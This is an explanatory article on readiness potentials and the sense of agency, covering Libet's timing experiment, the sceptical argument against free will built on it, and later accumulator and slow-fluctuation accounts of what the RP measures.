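# Readiness Potentials, the Sense of Agency and the Timing of Conscious Intention in the Free-Will Debate

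## What are readiness potentials, the sense of agency and the dispute over free will?

The readiness potential (RP) is a slow negative shift in voltage at the scalp that builds for up to two seconds before a person moves at a moment of their own choosing. Hans Helmut Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered it in Freiburg in 1964. It became central to the free-will debate when Benjamin Libet and colleagues reported in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (1983) that the RP starts before people are aware of wanting to move. The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. It is sometimes mistaken, and some evidence suggests that people partly construct it after they act. Psychologists, neuroscientists and journalists have used findings about both the RP and the sense of agency to argue that conscious will is an illusion.

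People can easily confuse four questions in this debate: when the brain commits to an action, when the person becomes aware of intending it, whether the intention helps to cause the action, and whether determinism is true. Electrode recordings and clocks provide evidence on the first two. Knowing the order of events is not enough to answer the third. No recording of one person's brain could establish determinism, because it is a thesis about the whole universe and its laws.

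### How to record a brain before it acts

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure small voltage differences that arise when large numbers of neurons in the tissue below are active together. It tracks changes from one millisecond to the next but locates their source only roughly. Electromyography (EMG) uses electrodes over a muscle to record the electrical activity of its contraction. An RP experiment needs both, EEG to record brain activity and EMG to detect when the muscle starts to contract. Going by the figures in *What Is the Readiness Potential?* (Schurger, Hu and colleagues, 2021), contraction starts roughly 50 ms before the movement itself, so intervals measured back from a button press will be slightly longer than those measured back from the start of contraction.

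Nobody can see an RP in the EEG before a single movement. Kornhuber and Deecke measured a shift of 10 to 15 microvolts (millionths of a volt), and other brain activity, blinks and muscle twitches hide it. Schurger and colleagues put the signal at about a tenth the size of the noise.

Averaging is the standard way to pick out a small brain response from the rest of the EEG, and in the early 1960s it worked well for reactions to a flash or a click. The experimenter repeated the stimulus many times, and a machine added up the stretches of EEG that followed. Voluntary movements have no external stimulus to serve as a trigger, and the activity of interest comes before the movement. In *Readiness for Movement*, Kornhuber and Deecke (1989) recalled having lunch in a Freiburg garden in the spring of 1964, when Kornhuber was chief physician at the neurological clinic and Deecke was his doctoral student.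 They complained that brain research was all about passive responses and decided to look for electrical signs of the will. They recorded EEG and muscle activity (EMG) on magnetic tape and, having neither reverse playback nor a programmable computer, physically turned the tape over. When the tape played backwards, the burst of muscle activity came first and could trigger the averaging of the EEG from the seconds before the movement.

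Kornhuber and Deecke published the discovery that year under the name *Bereitschaftspotential*, German for readiness potential, and the full study in 1965. In the study, twelve healthy people made abrupt hand or foot movements over 94 sessions, with more than 100 movements in each recording. Armstrong, Sale and Cunnington (2018) report in *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* that participants had to wait between 15 and 25 seconds after each finger movement before making the next. In the averaged recordings, the voltage began to turn negative about a second and a half before the finger moved. This shift was larger when participants were engaged in the task than when they were indifferent to it. For comparison, Kornhuber and Deecke also recorded passive limb movements. The potentials after the movement looked much alike in both cases, but the slow negative shift beforehand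 appeared only with voluntary movements.

The modern version of the technique, movement-locked averaging, does with software what the upturned tape did. A program finds each movement onset, cuts out a stretch of EEG around it (from 2,000 ms before to 500 ms after, say), lines the stretches up at the onset, and takes the mean at every time point. Write the voltage on trial $i$ at time $t$ as a signal common to all trials plus noise peculiar to that one, $x_i(t) = s(t) + n_i(t)$. The mean over $N$ trials is then

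$$\bar{x}(t) = s(t) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i(t)$$

If the noise is independent from trial to trial, the last term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Noise ten times the size of the signal falls to the signal's size after 100 trials and to half that size after 400. Schurger and colleagues note that experimenters have needed more than 30 trials to reveal the RP at all. Pooling participants helps considerably, and the RP is highly replicable in group averages.

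The equation assumes that $s(t)$ occurs in the same form before every movement, but averages of quite different single-trial waveforms can produce the same smooth curve. Because the method starts from movements, it also leaves out every stretch of recording in which nobody moved, and this omission has since become central to the dispute over what the RP measures. Kornhuber and Deecke had no doubt that the RP was the sign of "planning, preparation, and initiation of volitional acts".

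### Early, late and lateralized

The curve has two parts. Schurger and colleagues describe an early RP that runs from about 1,500 to 400 ms before movement. It rises gently and about equally over both halves of the brain, and researchers have traced it to the supplementary motor area and premotor cortex, regions toward the front and middle of the brain that help prepare movements. The late RP covers roughly the last 400 ms. It rises more steeply and comes mainly from the primary motor cortex, which sends commands toward the muscles. Each half of the motor cortex controls the opposite side of the body, so the late RP is larger over the left hemisphere before a movement of the right hand.

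These times are approximate. Published estimates of when the RP starts range from half a second to two seconds before movement, partly because tasks differ and partly because the RP curves gradually away from a flat line and has no obvious starting point.

Researchers calculate the lateralized readiness potential (LRP) from the same recordings by subtracting the voltage over the motor cortex on the same side as the moving hand from the voltage over the motor cortex on the opposite side. Suppose that, shortly before a right-hand press, the voltage is −6 microvolts on the left side and −4 on the right. The LRP is then −2 microvolts. A second earlier, both sides might be at −3, giving an LRP of zero even though the RP was well under way. The subtraction removes activity common to both hemispheres, so the LRP indicates which hand the brain is preparing to move. It usually appears 200 to 400 ms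 before movement. The review *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* treats the LRP as the more specific marker of movement preparation for this reason, since an early RP is compatible with the brain preparing to move either hand.

### Urges, decisions and intentions

Ruth is in a stuffy meeting room while a colleague gives a talk. She feels an urge to get up and open the window, but she stays seated because she would rather not interrupt. People often don't act on their urges. *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) treats an urge as a kind of wanting, which can pull a person toward an action without settling whether they will do it.

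Ruth thinks it over and decides to open the window when the talk ends. In *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, the philosopher Mele (2018) uses "decision" to mean the momentary act of forming an intention in response to uncertainty about what to do. The thinking that leads up to a decision may take minutes. Ruth now has a distal intention, an intention to do something later or when some condition is met. Unlike her urge, this intention settles the matter, so she can stop weighing the question and listen to the talk.

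When the talk ends, Ruth has a proximal intention, which is to open the window now. She may have formed it without a further decision, because there was nothing left for her to be uncertain about. Mele gives the example of unlocking his office door in the morning, which he intends to do and does intentionally without having to make up his mind. *Perception is not all-purpose* sets out the usual picture in the philosophy of action, in which distal intentions lead to proximal ones, which set the body moving.

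Laboratory studies of the RP deal almost entirely with proximal intentions. But a volunteer who agrees to flex a finger every so often for the next few minutes also forms a distal intention before recording begins. Armstrong and colleagues report the suggestion that this early decision lets the later movements start without conscious help.

Researchers also disagree about whether an intention has to be conscious. The psychologist Daniel Wegner defined intentions as conscious states. Triggiani and colleagues ask readers to recall the last time they signalled for a left turn, and whether they were aware of meaning to signal as well as meaning to. If intentions are by definition conscious from their onset, no intention can begin before the person is aware of it, and any earlier brain activity must be something else. If intentions need not be conscious, it makes sense to ask how long a person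 has had an intention before noticing it.

### Doing something, feeling that one did it, and judging that one did

Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, distinguishes the fact of who did what, the experience of control that goes with it, and the judgement a person makes about that fact. If Ruth turns a handle to open a window and cool air comes in, it is a fact about agency that she opened the window. While she does it, she also has a feeling of agency, a sense that the movement and the cool air are her doing. If someone asks who let the cold in and she answers "I did", she is reporting a judgement. *The experience of agency* (Synofzik et al., 2013) describes the feeling as automatic and wordless, and the judgement as a belief that also draws on context, background knowledge and social norms. It treats both as levels of the sense of agency, whereas Haggard uses that term only for the experience,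 but this is a difference in terminology.

The distinction is useful because the three do not always agree. Suppose a motor in the ceiling happened to swing the window open just as Ruth touched the handle. She could feel that she had opened it and be wrong, a false positive in Haggard's terms. If a caretaker told her about the motor, her judgement would change, though perhaps not her memory of how it felt.

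False negatives also occur. Some patients with damage to the middle of the frontal lobes have anarchic hand syndrome, in which a hand moves in response to nearby objects and the patient experiences the movements as involuntary and not self-generated. Some people with psychosis feel that an outside influence is causing their own thoughts and actions, and a few feel in control of events on which they have no effect. Courts routinely deal with mismatches like these. A guilty verdict is a judgement of agency made by other people, and it may contradict the defendant's own account.

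The sense of agency also differs from the sense that a body is one's own. In an example from *Agency and Anxiety*, somebody shoves me from behind. I experience the lurch forward as mine because my body is moving, but at first I do not feel that I started it.

### The positions on free will

Philosophers use "free will" to mean a significant kind of control over one's actions, in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002). They disagree about what that control requires, for instance whether a free person must have been able to do otherwise. Many assume that moral responsibility depends on free will. In Mele's version of this assumption, a being that never had free will would not be responsible for anything, though a drunk driver can be responsible for a crash he did not freely cause.

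Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Compatibilists hold that people could have free will even if determinism were true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for incompatibilism* (2003), incompatibilists think that if determinism is true, nobody has ever had free will. Because this claim is conditional, someone can be an incompatibilist without believing in determinism.

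Libertarianism, which here is not a political position, combines incompatibilism with the claim that people have free will, and so implies that determinism is false. Free-will sceptics hold that nobody has free will, some because they accept both determinism and incompatibilism. Others think that free will, or the responsibility that goes with it, is impossible whether or not determinism is true. In *Free will*, Strawson (2011) sets out an argument of this second kind, that nothing can be truly morally responsible, and adds that it does little to shake most people's conviction that they are responsible.

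In this debate, epiphenomenalism is the claim that conscious intentions accompany actions without causing them. Wegner compared the experience of willing to a ship's compass, which indicates the ship's course but does not steer it. Mele points out that this differs from the older philosophical doctrine of the same name, which holds that no mental event causes any physical event. Wegner's thesis, as Mele understands it, denies that either conscious intentions or the brain states that go with them play a causal role in bodily movement. An experiment can count against Wegner's thesis, but it cannot test the older doctrine, because no experiment could separate an intention from its own brain state to see what each would do alone.

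"My choice was determined" and "my conscious intention did nothing" are separate claims, though they are easily confused. Suppose determinism is true. Then the state of the world a hundred years ago, together with the laws of nature, fixed that Ruth would open the window at ten past three. It did so through the events in between, including the stale air, her decision to wait and her intention to get up now. Without that intention she would have stayed in her chair, so it affected what she did even though her choice was determined.

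Now suppose determinism is false. A chance event in Ruth's brain, which nothing beforehand determined, has two separate effects. It sends a command to her muscles, and a moment later it gives her the conscious experience of intending to open the window. Her arm would have moved in the same way without that experience, so her conscious intention had no effect on the movement, even though nothing determined her choice.

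Compatibilists think people can act freely even if determinism is true. But proof that conscious intentions have no effect on what people do would be a problem for compatibilists and libertarians alike, at least those who hold, as many people do, that acting freely requires consciously starting and controlling one's actions.

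## What did Benjamin Libet's experiment find, and what was it said to show?

People who think science has supplied such a proof usually cite the experiment that Benjamin Libet, a neurophysiologist in San Francisco, published with three colleagues in 1983. Libet wanted to know when a person's wish to move appears during the buildup of the RP. In his 1999 essay *Do We Have Free Will?*, he recalled that measuring this had at first seemed "an impossible goal". The team solved the problem by having people watch a very fast clock and report where its hand had been when they first felt the wish.

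Libet's earlier work, described in *Decoding time from space*, gave him reason to expect brain activity to start well before a person is aware of wishing to move. He had stimulated the part of the cortex that processes touch and found that the pulses had to continue for about half a second to produce a conscious sensation. A wish to move might also need that much brain activity to become conscious.

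### Flicking a wrist and watching a dial

Six right-handed college students took part. One had such small RPs and such poor recordings that Libet and colleagues could not use much of her data, so the results come from five people. Each trained for at least half a day and then returned for six to eight half-day sessions, usually a week apart.

The student reclined in a lounge chair about two metres from a small round screen and looked at its centre. A spot of light started at twelve o'clock and circled the edge once every 2.56 seconds. The dial had 60 divisions, like the seconds on a watch, but the spot crossed each one in about 43 ms. The student let it go round once and then, whenever they felt like it, quickly flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand. Earlier researchers had asked people to move within about 30 seconds, but Libet and colleagues dropped that limit and told students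 to let the urge come by itself, "without any preplanning or concentration on when to act". One of the two groups of students received this instruction only partway through the sessions.

Forty movements made up a series, and each series yielded one averaged RP. After every trial the student reported the spot's position at the moment of one particular experience, which stayed the same throughout the series:

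- W was the moment they first became aware of wanting to move. The experimenters also offered the words "urge", "intention" and "decision", but students mostly settled on "wanting" or "urge".
- M was the moment they became aware of actually moving.
- S was the moment they felt a faint electrical pulse on the back of the hand. In these series they made no movement, and the experimenter delivered the pulse at a time they could not predict.

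In some sessions, students recalled the spot's position on the dial from memory. In others, the spot jumped to a new resting place at the end of the trial, and they only had to say whether their awareness had come before, after or at the same time as the time shown there. There were 40 resting places, 15 ms apart, so the experimenters could work out W by counting. In one series, the latest resting place was 200 ms after the start of muscle activity. The student put awareness first 19 times and answered "together" eight times. Each "together" counted as half, for a total of 23. Counting back 23 steps gives 200 − 23 × 15 = −145 ms, or 145 ms before the muscle became active.

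The two methods gave similar values for W, which is some evidence that W did not depend on how students had to answer, though any error in noticing where the spot was would affect both methods.

### The timeline

Students sometimes said that, before some of the 40 movements, they had loosely planned to move within the next second or so. In 1982 Libet and colleagues had found that RPs started earlier in series with such preplanning (type I) than in series where students reported none (type II). In a few series without preplanning, the RP started later still (type III). The averages for 1983, in milliseconds relative to the start of muscle activity, were as follows.

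| Type of series | Number of series | RP onset | W | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (some preplanning) | 12 | −1,025 | −233 | about 800 |
| II (none reported) | 20 | −535 | −192 | 343 |
| III (none reported, late RP) | 5 | −270 | −183 | 87 |

Rounded, the type II row gives the famous result that the RP starts at −550 ms and the wish to move appears at −200 ms, about 350 ms later. Libet and colleagues gave these series the most weight because they thought the type II RP reflected the process that starts a spontaneous act, whereas the earlier part of a type I RP might reflect more general preparation. Frith and Haggard (2018), in *Volition and the Brain*, observe that later readers have mostly forgotten or ignored the distinction. They also find its significance unclear, since the experimenters asked the students to act spontaneously and the students reported doing so.

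The S series tested how accurately students timed events with the clock. They reported the skin pulse about 50 ms before it happened. If they made the same error when timing their wishes, the true W was about 50 ms later than reported, at −200 − (−50) = −150 ms, which widens the gap from 350 to about 400 ms. When Libet and colleagues corrected each type II series with the S from the same session, which they could do for 14 of the 20, the average gap was 366 ms. The correction assumes that people time a wish with the same bias as a skin pulse, which can't be checked directly because the true time of a wish isn't independently known.

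Libet and colleagues put the smallest gap between the start of the RP and W in any type II series at about 150 ms. In two type III series, however, the RP started less than 20 ms before W. Correcting for reporting errors can also bring a type II gap below 150 ms. One student tended to report the pulse late instead of early, by 135 ms in his first session, and correcting for this reduces the gap in that session's type II series from 175 to 40 ms.

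The size of the gap also depends on how one decides where a gradual curve begins. The onsets in the table are judgements by eye, which a second investigator checked. Libet and colleagues also calculated the onset as the point after which 90 per cent of the area under the curve lay. This barely changed the type II average, but it raised the type III gap from 87 to 334 ms and cut the type I gap to about 500 ms. For the student who reported pulses late, it puts the start of the RP 65 ms *after* the corrected W in the same session.

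These are exceptions, and the overall order was consistent. In 26 of the 36 series, none of the 40 W reports came before the start of the averaged RP, and in eight others only one to three did. But these counts compare individual reports with an average. Libet and colleagues had no RPs for single movements, so they could not determine whether the RP or W came first on any given trial.

Students reported moving (M) about 86 ms before their muscles became active. Libet and colleagues suggested that M might reflect awareness of the brain's outgoing command rather than the feeling of the hand moving. In three series, students also said that a few of their movements had surprised them because they hadn't noticed any wish to move. Libet and colleagues found this encouraging, because it suggested that students were not inventing a prior wish just because the experimenters had asked for one. It also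 suggests that people can make this kind of movement without a conscious wish, or at least without one they can recall.

### How well has the order held up?

If the RP caused people's awareness of wanting to move, earlier RPs should go with earlier awareness. Libet's averages give some reason to doubt this, since RP onset differs by about 750 ms between type I and type III series, while W differs by only 50 ms.

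Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer tested this in 1999, using the LRP as well as the RP. Eight people watched a similar clock and pressed a key with the left or right index finger, sometimes choosing the hand on each trial. They reported when they first began to prepare the movement, on average about 350 ms before the key press. Haggard and Eimer then split each person's trials into halves with early awareness (−530 ms on average) and late awareness (−179 ms). The RP did not start earlier when awareness was early, but the LRP did, at −906 ms compared with −713 ms. This difference just reached statistical significance (p = 0.036, one-tailed).

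They concluded, according to Haggard and Libet's *Conscious Intention and Brain Activity*, that awareness of intention goes with selecting a specific action, not with the earliest stage of initiating one. On this view, anyone defending conscious control has to explain only the gap between the LRP and W. The size of that gap again depends on how one defines onset. A stricter criterion, requiring the LRP to clearly exceed the noise, put its onset 377 ms later on average. That would place the onset at about the same time as W on the early-awareness trials and about 160 ms before W on the others.

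Two of the eight participants accounted for most of this finding, however, and researchers who repeated the experiment with more people did not find the link between W and the LRP. In a 2002 experiment, W even came before the LRP.

The order of the RP and W can also change, at least for individuals. *Lost in time* (2015) reports a replication in which one method of determining RP onset reversed Libet's order for one participant, and argues that averages cannot support claims about whether the RP causes the intention.

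Braun, Wessler and Friese (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments*, combined the published results of 43 studies with 804 participants in total. Most of these studies had measured only people's reports, and just six, with 53 participants in total, allowed a comparison of brain activity with W. In those six, brain activity began 479 ms before W on average (95% confidence interval 344 to 614 ms). Braun and colleagues also estimated that the true gap in a comparable new study would probably fall between 116 and 842 ms. Brain activity starts first across that whole range, so the direction of Libet's result looks sound even though its size is very uncertain.

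Some of the six studies measured the RP and others the LRP, and they determined onset in different ways. Six more studies had recorded brain activity alongside people's reports but had not published its onset, and Braun and colleagues asked unsuccessfully for the data. They counted only one full replication of the 1983 experiment, published in 2018. It reproduced the main findings but differed from the original in the students' introspective reports and in the number of RPs it found. There is much more evidence on W, which averaged 122 ms before muscle activity across 33 studies, somewhat later than Libet's 200 ms.

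### The sceptical argument

Getting from this order of events to the conclusion that nobody has free will takes several steps. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. The start of the RP marks the moment when the brain decides to make the movement.
2. W marks the moment when the conscious intention to make it begins.
3. The RP starts about 350 ms before W.
4. Something that happens later cannot have initiated what was already under way. So the conscious intention did not initiate the movement.
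5. What is true of these movements is true of ordinary choices.
6. An act is free only if a conscious intention initiates it. So people's ordinary choices are not free.

Only premise 3 is a measurement. Premises 1 and 2 are interpretations of it, premise 5 is a generalization from it, and premise 6 is a claim about free will that electrode recordings could not confirm.

Libet and colleagues foresaw the objection to premise 1 that brain activity might wander at random until it reaches a threshold, with the decision happening only then, at about the time of W. They replied that something would still have to start the drift toward the threshold when the RP begins, so the process would still begin unconsciously. A central dispute about the RP is now whether anything does have to start that drift. At the third annual meeting of the Neurophilosophy of Free Will Consortium, one speaker said they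 had once taken such early signals as evidence of unconscious decisions but had changed their mind, partly because their own group had found that an RP can arise without a movement following.

Premise 2 assumes that W refers to intentions and that people can time their intentions accurately. But students mostly described what they were timing as "wanting" or an "urge". Ruth had an urge to open the window long before she intended to, and another urge might have passed without leading to an intention. If W marks an urge, the argument needs a further reason to think that the intention began at the same moment.

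The step in premise 4 is sound, but it shows less than people often think. Suppose a friend suggests going to a film and Ruth agrees. The friend initiated the outing, but Ruth would not have gone if she had not agreed. In the same way, a conscious intention could be needed for a movement without starting it. The argument therefore does not establish epiphenomenalism, and determinism plays no part in it.

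Premise 6 has support in law, which, as Frith and Haggard point out, defines an action as a physical movement together with a conscious intent that stands in the right causal relation to it. But this definition does not obviously require the intent to be the first cause in the chain. *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* makes the broader point that the argument from Libet's results must take a different form for each kind of free will. For example, someone who thinks freedom consists in acting on one's reasons need not accept premise 6 as it stands.

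Braun and colleagues name the psychologists Daniel Wegner and John Bargh among those who built on Libet's findings to argue that free will does not exist. Others, including Susan Pockett and Henry Roediger, used the findings to question whether conscious mental states cause behaviour.

### What Libet concluded

Libet was not among them. The 1983 paper concludes that the brain "'decides' to initiate or, at the least, prepare to initiate the act" before the person is aware of any decision. The sceptical argument works only if the brain has already decided, because a brain that is merely preparing may still do something else. Libet and colleagues also described two ways conscious control could survive. People might consciously cancel a movement already in preparation, and the results did not rule out that people consciously initiate acts they have deliberated about.

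By 1999 Libet had become bolder about premise 5. Students who had roughly planned when to move still reported the final wish at about 200 ms before moving, and the readiness potential still came first. Libet took this to indicate that the same sequence might precede every voluntary act, however much deliberation came first. He compared this step to measuring the charge on an electron in one apparatus and applying the value everywhere. He acknowledged that this was an extrapolation. It is a large one, because the students had planned only when to flick a wrist, and nothing important to them depended on it.

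Libet rejected premise 6. The corrected W came 150 ms before the movement, and the cortex could no longer stop the movement in the last 50 ms, so a person had about 100 ms in which to consciously veto it. Students had mentioned suppressing some urges, but there was no RP to examine in those cases because the recording was triggered by muscle activity. In a separate experiment, people preparing to move at a prearranged time cancelled the movement within the last 100 to 200 ms, after a large RP had built up.

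In 1985 Libet also considered whether a movement needs a conscious trigger to go ahead, but he came to think this unlikely because people carry out automatic actions without one. That left vetoing movements as the role for conscious will. On this view, impulses "bubble up" unconsciously and people consciously decide which to let through. Libet noted that most of the Ten Commandments tell people what not to do, and concluded that it is unreasonable to blame someone for an urge they do not act on.

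Libet did not think his findings settled whether determinism is true. In the essay, he calls both determinism and its denial unproven, and argues that a free will not determined by natural laws is at least as good a scientific option as the alternative, because almost everyone has the experience of choosing freely. Sceptics can accept that people have this experience but will want an independent reason to trust it.

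Libet recognized a problem with the veto. If awareness of anything takes about half a second of brain activity, then awareness of deciding to veto should take that long too, and the veto would begin as unconsciously as the urge. He answered that the awareness might depend on earlier unconscious activity that does not determine what the person decides, and that no experiment contradicted this. But no experiment supported it either, and it exempts the veto from the reasoning he applied to the wish to move. Some critics suggested a simpler solution, that a veto with an unconscious origin could still be the person's own free choice. Libet rejected this, arguing that we do not hold people responsible for what they do unconsciously, as in an epileptic seizure. But someone having a seizure cannot respond to reasons, whereas a student who holds back an urge to shout an obscenity at a professor, Libet's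 own example of a veto, does so because of the consequences of shouting it.

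## What does the readiness potential measure?

The first premise of the sceptical argument is that the start of the RP marks when the brain decides to move. Most researchers held this view for about forty years. They took the RP to be preparation for a movement that the brain had already settled on before the person was aware of it. Late-decision accounts hold instead that the brain commits to moving only in the last few hundred milliseconds before the movement, and that the earlier part of the RP reflects activity that could equally have ended without one.

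The classic reading leaves it unclear why the brain should need a second or more to carry out a decision to flex a finger, or why the delay should vary so much. In their 2021 review, Schurger and colleagues add that efforts to predict individual movements from the RP in real time have done only modestly better than chance. A similar buildup precedes self-initiated walking even in crayfish.

Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller tested the classic reading in *Brain Preparation Before a Voluntary Action* (2010) by looking for the same signal before decisions *not* to move. Each trial began with a letter showing which hand to use. A tone followed at an unpredictable time, and volunteers either tapped a key as fast as they could or did nothing. They were told to tap about half the time and not to decide in advance. Before the tone, the voltage turned negative to about the same extent whether or not they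 then tapped. A signal that precedes both choices equally cannot be the decision to move, so Trevena and Miller concluded that Libet's results were not evidence of unconscious initiation.

A defender of the classic reading can reply that these volunteers were waiting for a tone. Slow negative waves very like the RP also build up when people expect a cue to respond to, or feedback that requires no response. Trevena and Miller may therefore have recorded the effect of expecting the tone. But Schurger and colleagues report that nobody has established whether such waves differ from the RP, which makes it risky to treat the RP as a sign of a decision.

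### A noisy signal and a threshold

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed an explanation of the RP's shape that does not require the RP to follow a decision. They adapted the accumulator model from research on perception. In this model, when someone has to say whether a cloud of flickering dots is drifting left or right, the brain adds up the noisy evidence from moment to moment, and the person responds when the total reaches a threshold. Libet's students had no evidence about when to move, so Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene proposed that the brain instead adds up a weak, constant push to get on with the task and its own background fluctuations.

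Their stochastic accumulator follows the equation

$$dx = (I - kx)\,dt + c\,\xi\sqrt{dt}$$

Here $x$ is the level of the signal and $dx$ is its change over a short time step $dt$. The constant $I$ is the push, which later papers call the imperative. It represents the volunteer's knowledge that they are supposed to move before too long. The leak, $k$, drains the signal faster the higher it gets. At each step, $\xi$ is a new random number from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and $c$ sets the size of the noise. "Noise" here means variation that the model does not explain, which may not be truly random. The signal starts each trial at zero and triggers a movement when it crosses the threshold.

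Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene set $c$ at 0.1 and used steps of one millisecond. The values that best matched how long people waited before moving were $I = 0.11$, $k = 0.5$ and a threshold of 0.298. In a single step the push adds 0.00011, whereas a typical random kick is about 0.003 up or down, nearly thirty times as large. The signal still climbs because the kicks tend to cancel out over many steps while the push adds up. The leak grows with the signal until, at a level of $I/k = 0.22$, it removes as much as the push adds. The signal then fluctuates around 0.22 with a standard deviation of $c/\sqrt{2k} = 0.1$.

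Without noise, the signal would rise towards its resting level of 0.22 and never reach the threshold of 0.298. The threshold is 0.078 above the resting level, or about 0.8 standard deviations. With noise, upward swings of that size are common, because about a fifth of a bell curve lies more than 0.8 standard deviations above its mean. The signal therefore crosses the threshold sooner or later, and Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene call this crossing the neural decision to move now.

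They give the example of reaching for coffee while reading a newspaper. Suppose Ruth puts a cup beside her, meaning to drink it. Her intention explains why she takes a sip at some point in the next few minutes. But there may be no explanation for why she reached for it at that moment and not half a second later, beyond the state of her background brain activity at the time.

### Averaging backwards from the threshold

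Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene simulated 1,000 trials, lined them up at the threshold crossing and averaged backwards in time, as experimenters do with EEG. The individual signals wandered up and down, but their average was a smooth ramp.

The ramp appears because the signal carries over from one moment to the next. Lining trials up at the crossing selects moments when the signal was high, and a signal that is high now was probably fairly high a second ago. This connection fades at a rate set by the leak. To a first approximation, the average level $s$ seconds before the signal crosses a threshold $\theta$ is

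$$\bar{x}(s) \approx \frac{I}{k} + \left(\theta - \frac{I}{k}\right)e^{-ks}$$

One second before the crossing, this gives 0.22 + 0.078 × $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.27. It gives about 0.25 two seconds before and 0.24 three seconds before. The RP is a negative voltage, so these values are turned upside down, which produces a curve that starts gently and steepens towards the movement.

The approximation assumes that the signal has already settled around 0.22 and ignores that each crossing is the first in its trial. Because the signal must stay below the threshold until it crosses, the true average is lower beforehand and rises more steeply at the end. The start of the trial also matters, because the signal is still climbing from zero. When Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) ran the model 10,000 times in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*,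 52.7% of the trials crossed within the first five seconds.

The same averaging bias would appear in share prices that move at random. If someone took every share that reached £100 for the first time and averaged the prices over the preceding weeks, the average would climb steadily, as if building up to some event. It would leave out all the shares that rose to £95 and fell back. Movement-locked averaging likewise leaves out every upward swing that did not end in a movement.

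On this account, the accumulator receives a constant push from the start of the trial, because the volunteer has agreed to move at some point. The final upward swing needs no special trigger when the averaged RP seems to begin, so the gradual start of the RP does not correspond to any event in the brain. Libet, by contrast, had argued that something must start the drift towards the threshold. If the account is right, the first premise of the sceptical argument is false, and the gap between the RP and W is not a gap between two events. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene put the decision about 150 ms before the button press, which is roughly when people report becoming aware of the urge to move.

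To test the model, they had 16 people do Libet's task, 14 of whom showed an RP. They chose the model's parameters from the waiting times alone, and its averaged signal closely matched the recorded RP ($r^2$ = 0.96) from three seconds to 150 ms before the press. They did not try to match the signal in the last 150 ms, which they attributed to the brain carrying out the movement.

A good match to the RP's shape is weaker evidence for a model than it seems. Bogler and colleagues set the model's constant input to zero, lowered the threshold to compensate, and still got a curve that looked like an RP, although the waiting times no longer fitted. Averaging backwards from a threshold produces a ramp so easily that little can be inferred from the RP's shape about which kind of signal lies behind it.

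### Interrupting people with a click

Unlike the classic reading, the accumulator model also predicts that the fluctuations should affect how quickly people can move even when they were not about to move, because they go on all the time. Thirteen of the volunteers repeated the task, but this time a click at an unpredictable moment sometimes told them to press the button at once. If the signal was close to the threshold when the click came, the press should have followed sooner.

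Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene compared the fastest third of these responses with the slowest third. In the half second before the click, the voltage was already more negative on trials with fast responses. The clicks were unpredictable, so people could not have been preparing for them. Some might have been about to press anyway, so the experimenters asked them to say "coincidence" when that happened and excluded those trials, about 4% of them. If people had simply grown readier to move as time passed, fast responses would have been more common late in a trial than early, but they were not.

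Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene noted that they had shown only that the RP could reflect spontaneous fluctuations. The most direct check would be to find these fluctuations in single trials, including trials without a movement. This is very hard because the RP is much smaller than the rest of the EEG. Schurger and colleagues describe a study that used the averaged RP as a template and found similar shapes in continuous recordings, but any template would find matches in a signal that noisy. In another study, the apparent RPs before individual movements were statistically indistinguishable from the ordinary fluctuations of a resting brain. We would expect this under the accumulator model, but a poor detection method would give the same result.

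### Slow waves and networks of neurons

The voltage at the scalp rises and falls slowly even when people are at rest. In *Catching the waves* (2016), Schmidt, Jo and colleagues proposed that people are more likely to start a voluntary action while the voltage is swinging in the negative direction. Schurger and colleagues explain that the motor system is thought to be somewhat more excitable then. Suppose every slow wave shifts the voltage by 6 microvolts, and people start two thirds of their movements during a negative shift and one third during a positive one. The average shift before movement is then 4 − 2 = 2 microvolts in the negative direction, even though a third of the movements followed a positive shift.

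Schmidt's group had earlier sorted the shifts before individual self-initiated movements into negative and positive ones, and concluded that spontaneous fluctuations account for a significant part of the RP. In *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* (2022), mice that pulled a lever for water showed a similar bias towards starting actions during particular phases of brain activity.

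The slow-wave proposal also contradicts the first premise. A negative swing could make a movement more likely without committing the brain to it. Movements would then tend to begin during negative swings, so the average signal before a movement would show a negative shift even though the swing was not a decision to move.

The origin of slow fluctuations still needs explaining, because single neurons fire in pulses that last about a millisecond. Jake Gavenas and colleagues (2024) simulated a network of such neurons with densely connected clusters and some slow-acting connections. Activity in the network ramped up spontaneously, starting about two seconds before it crossed a threshold. Neurons that ramped up together had already been firing in a correlated way before the ramp began. Gavenas and colleagues then found the same pattern in recordings from single neurons in the human medial frontal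 cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain.

This brings the fluctuation account closer to real neurons, although cells belonging to one preparation circuit might also fire together before a ramp. Gavenas told Medical Xpress (2024) that similar slow signals precede creative ideas and freely recalled memories. Uri Maoz, who worked on the study, said it showed that researchers are biased towards seeing a causal mechanism where there may be only a correlation. Griffin, Schurger and Garagnani simulated slow ramping in frontal and temporal brain areas for a 2025 conference poster, *Spontaneous emergence of slow ramping prior to decision states*, and still described the choice between early-decision and late-decision accounts as an ongoing debate.

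### Signs of preparation

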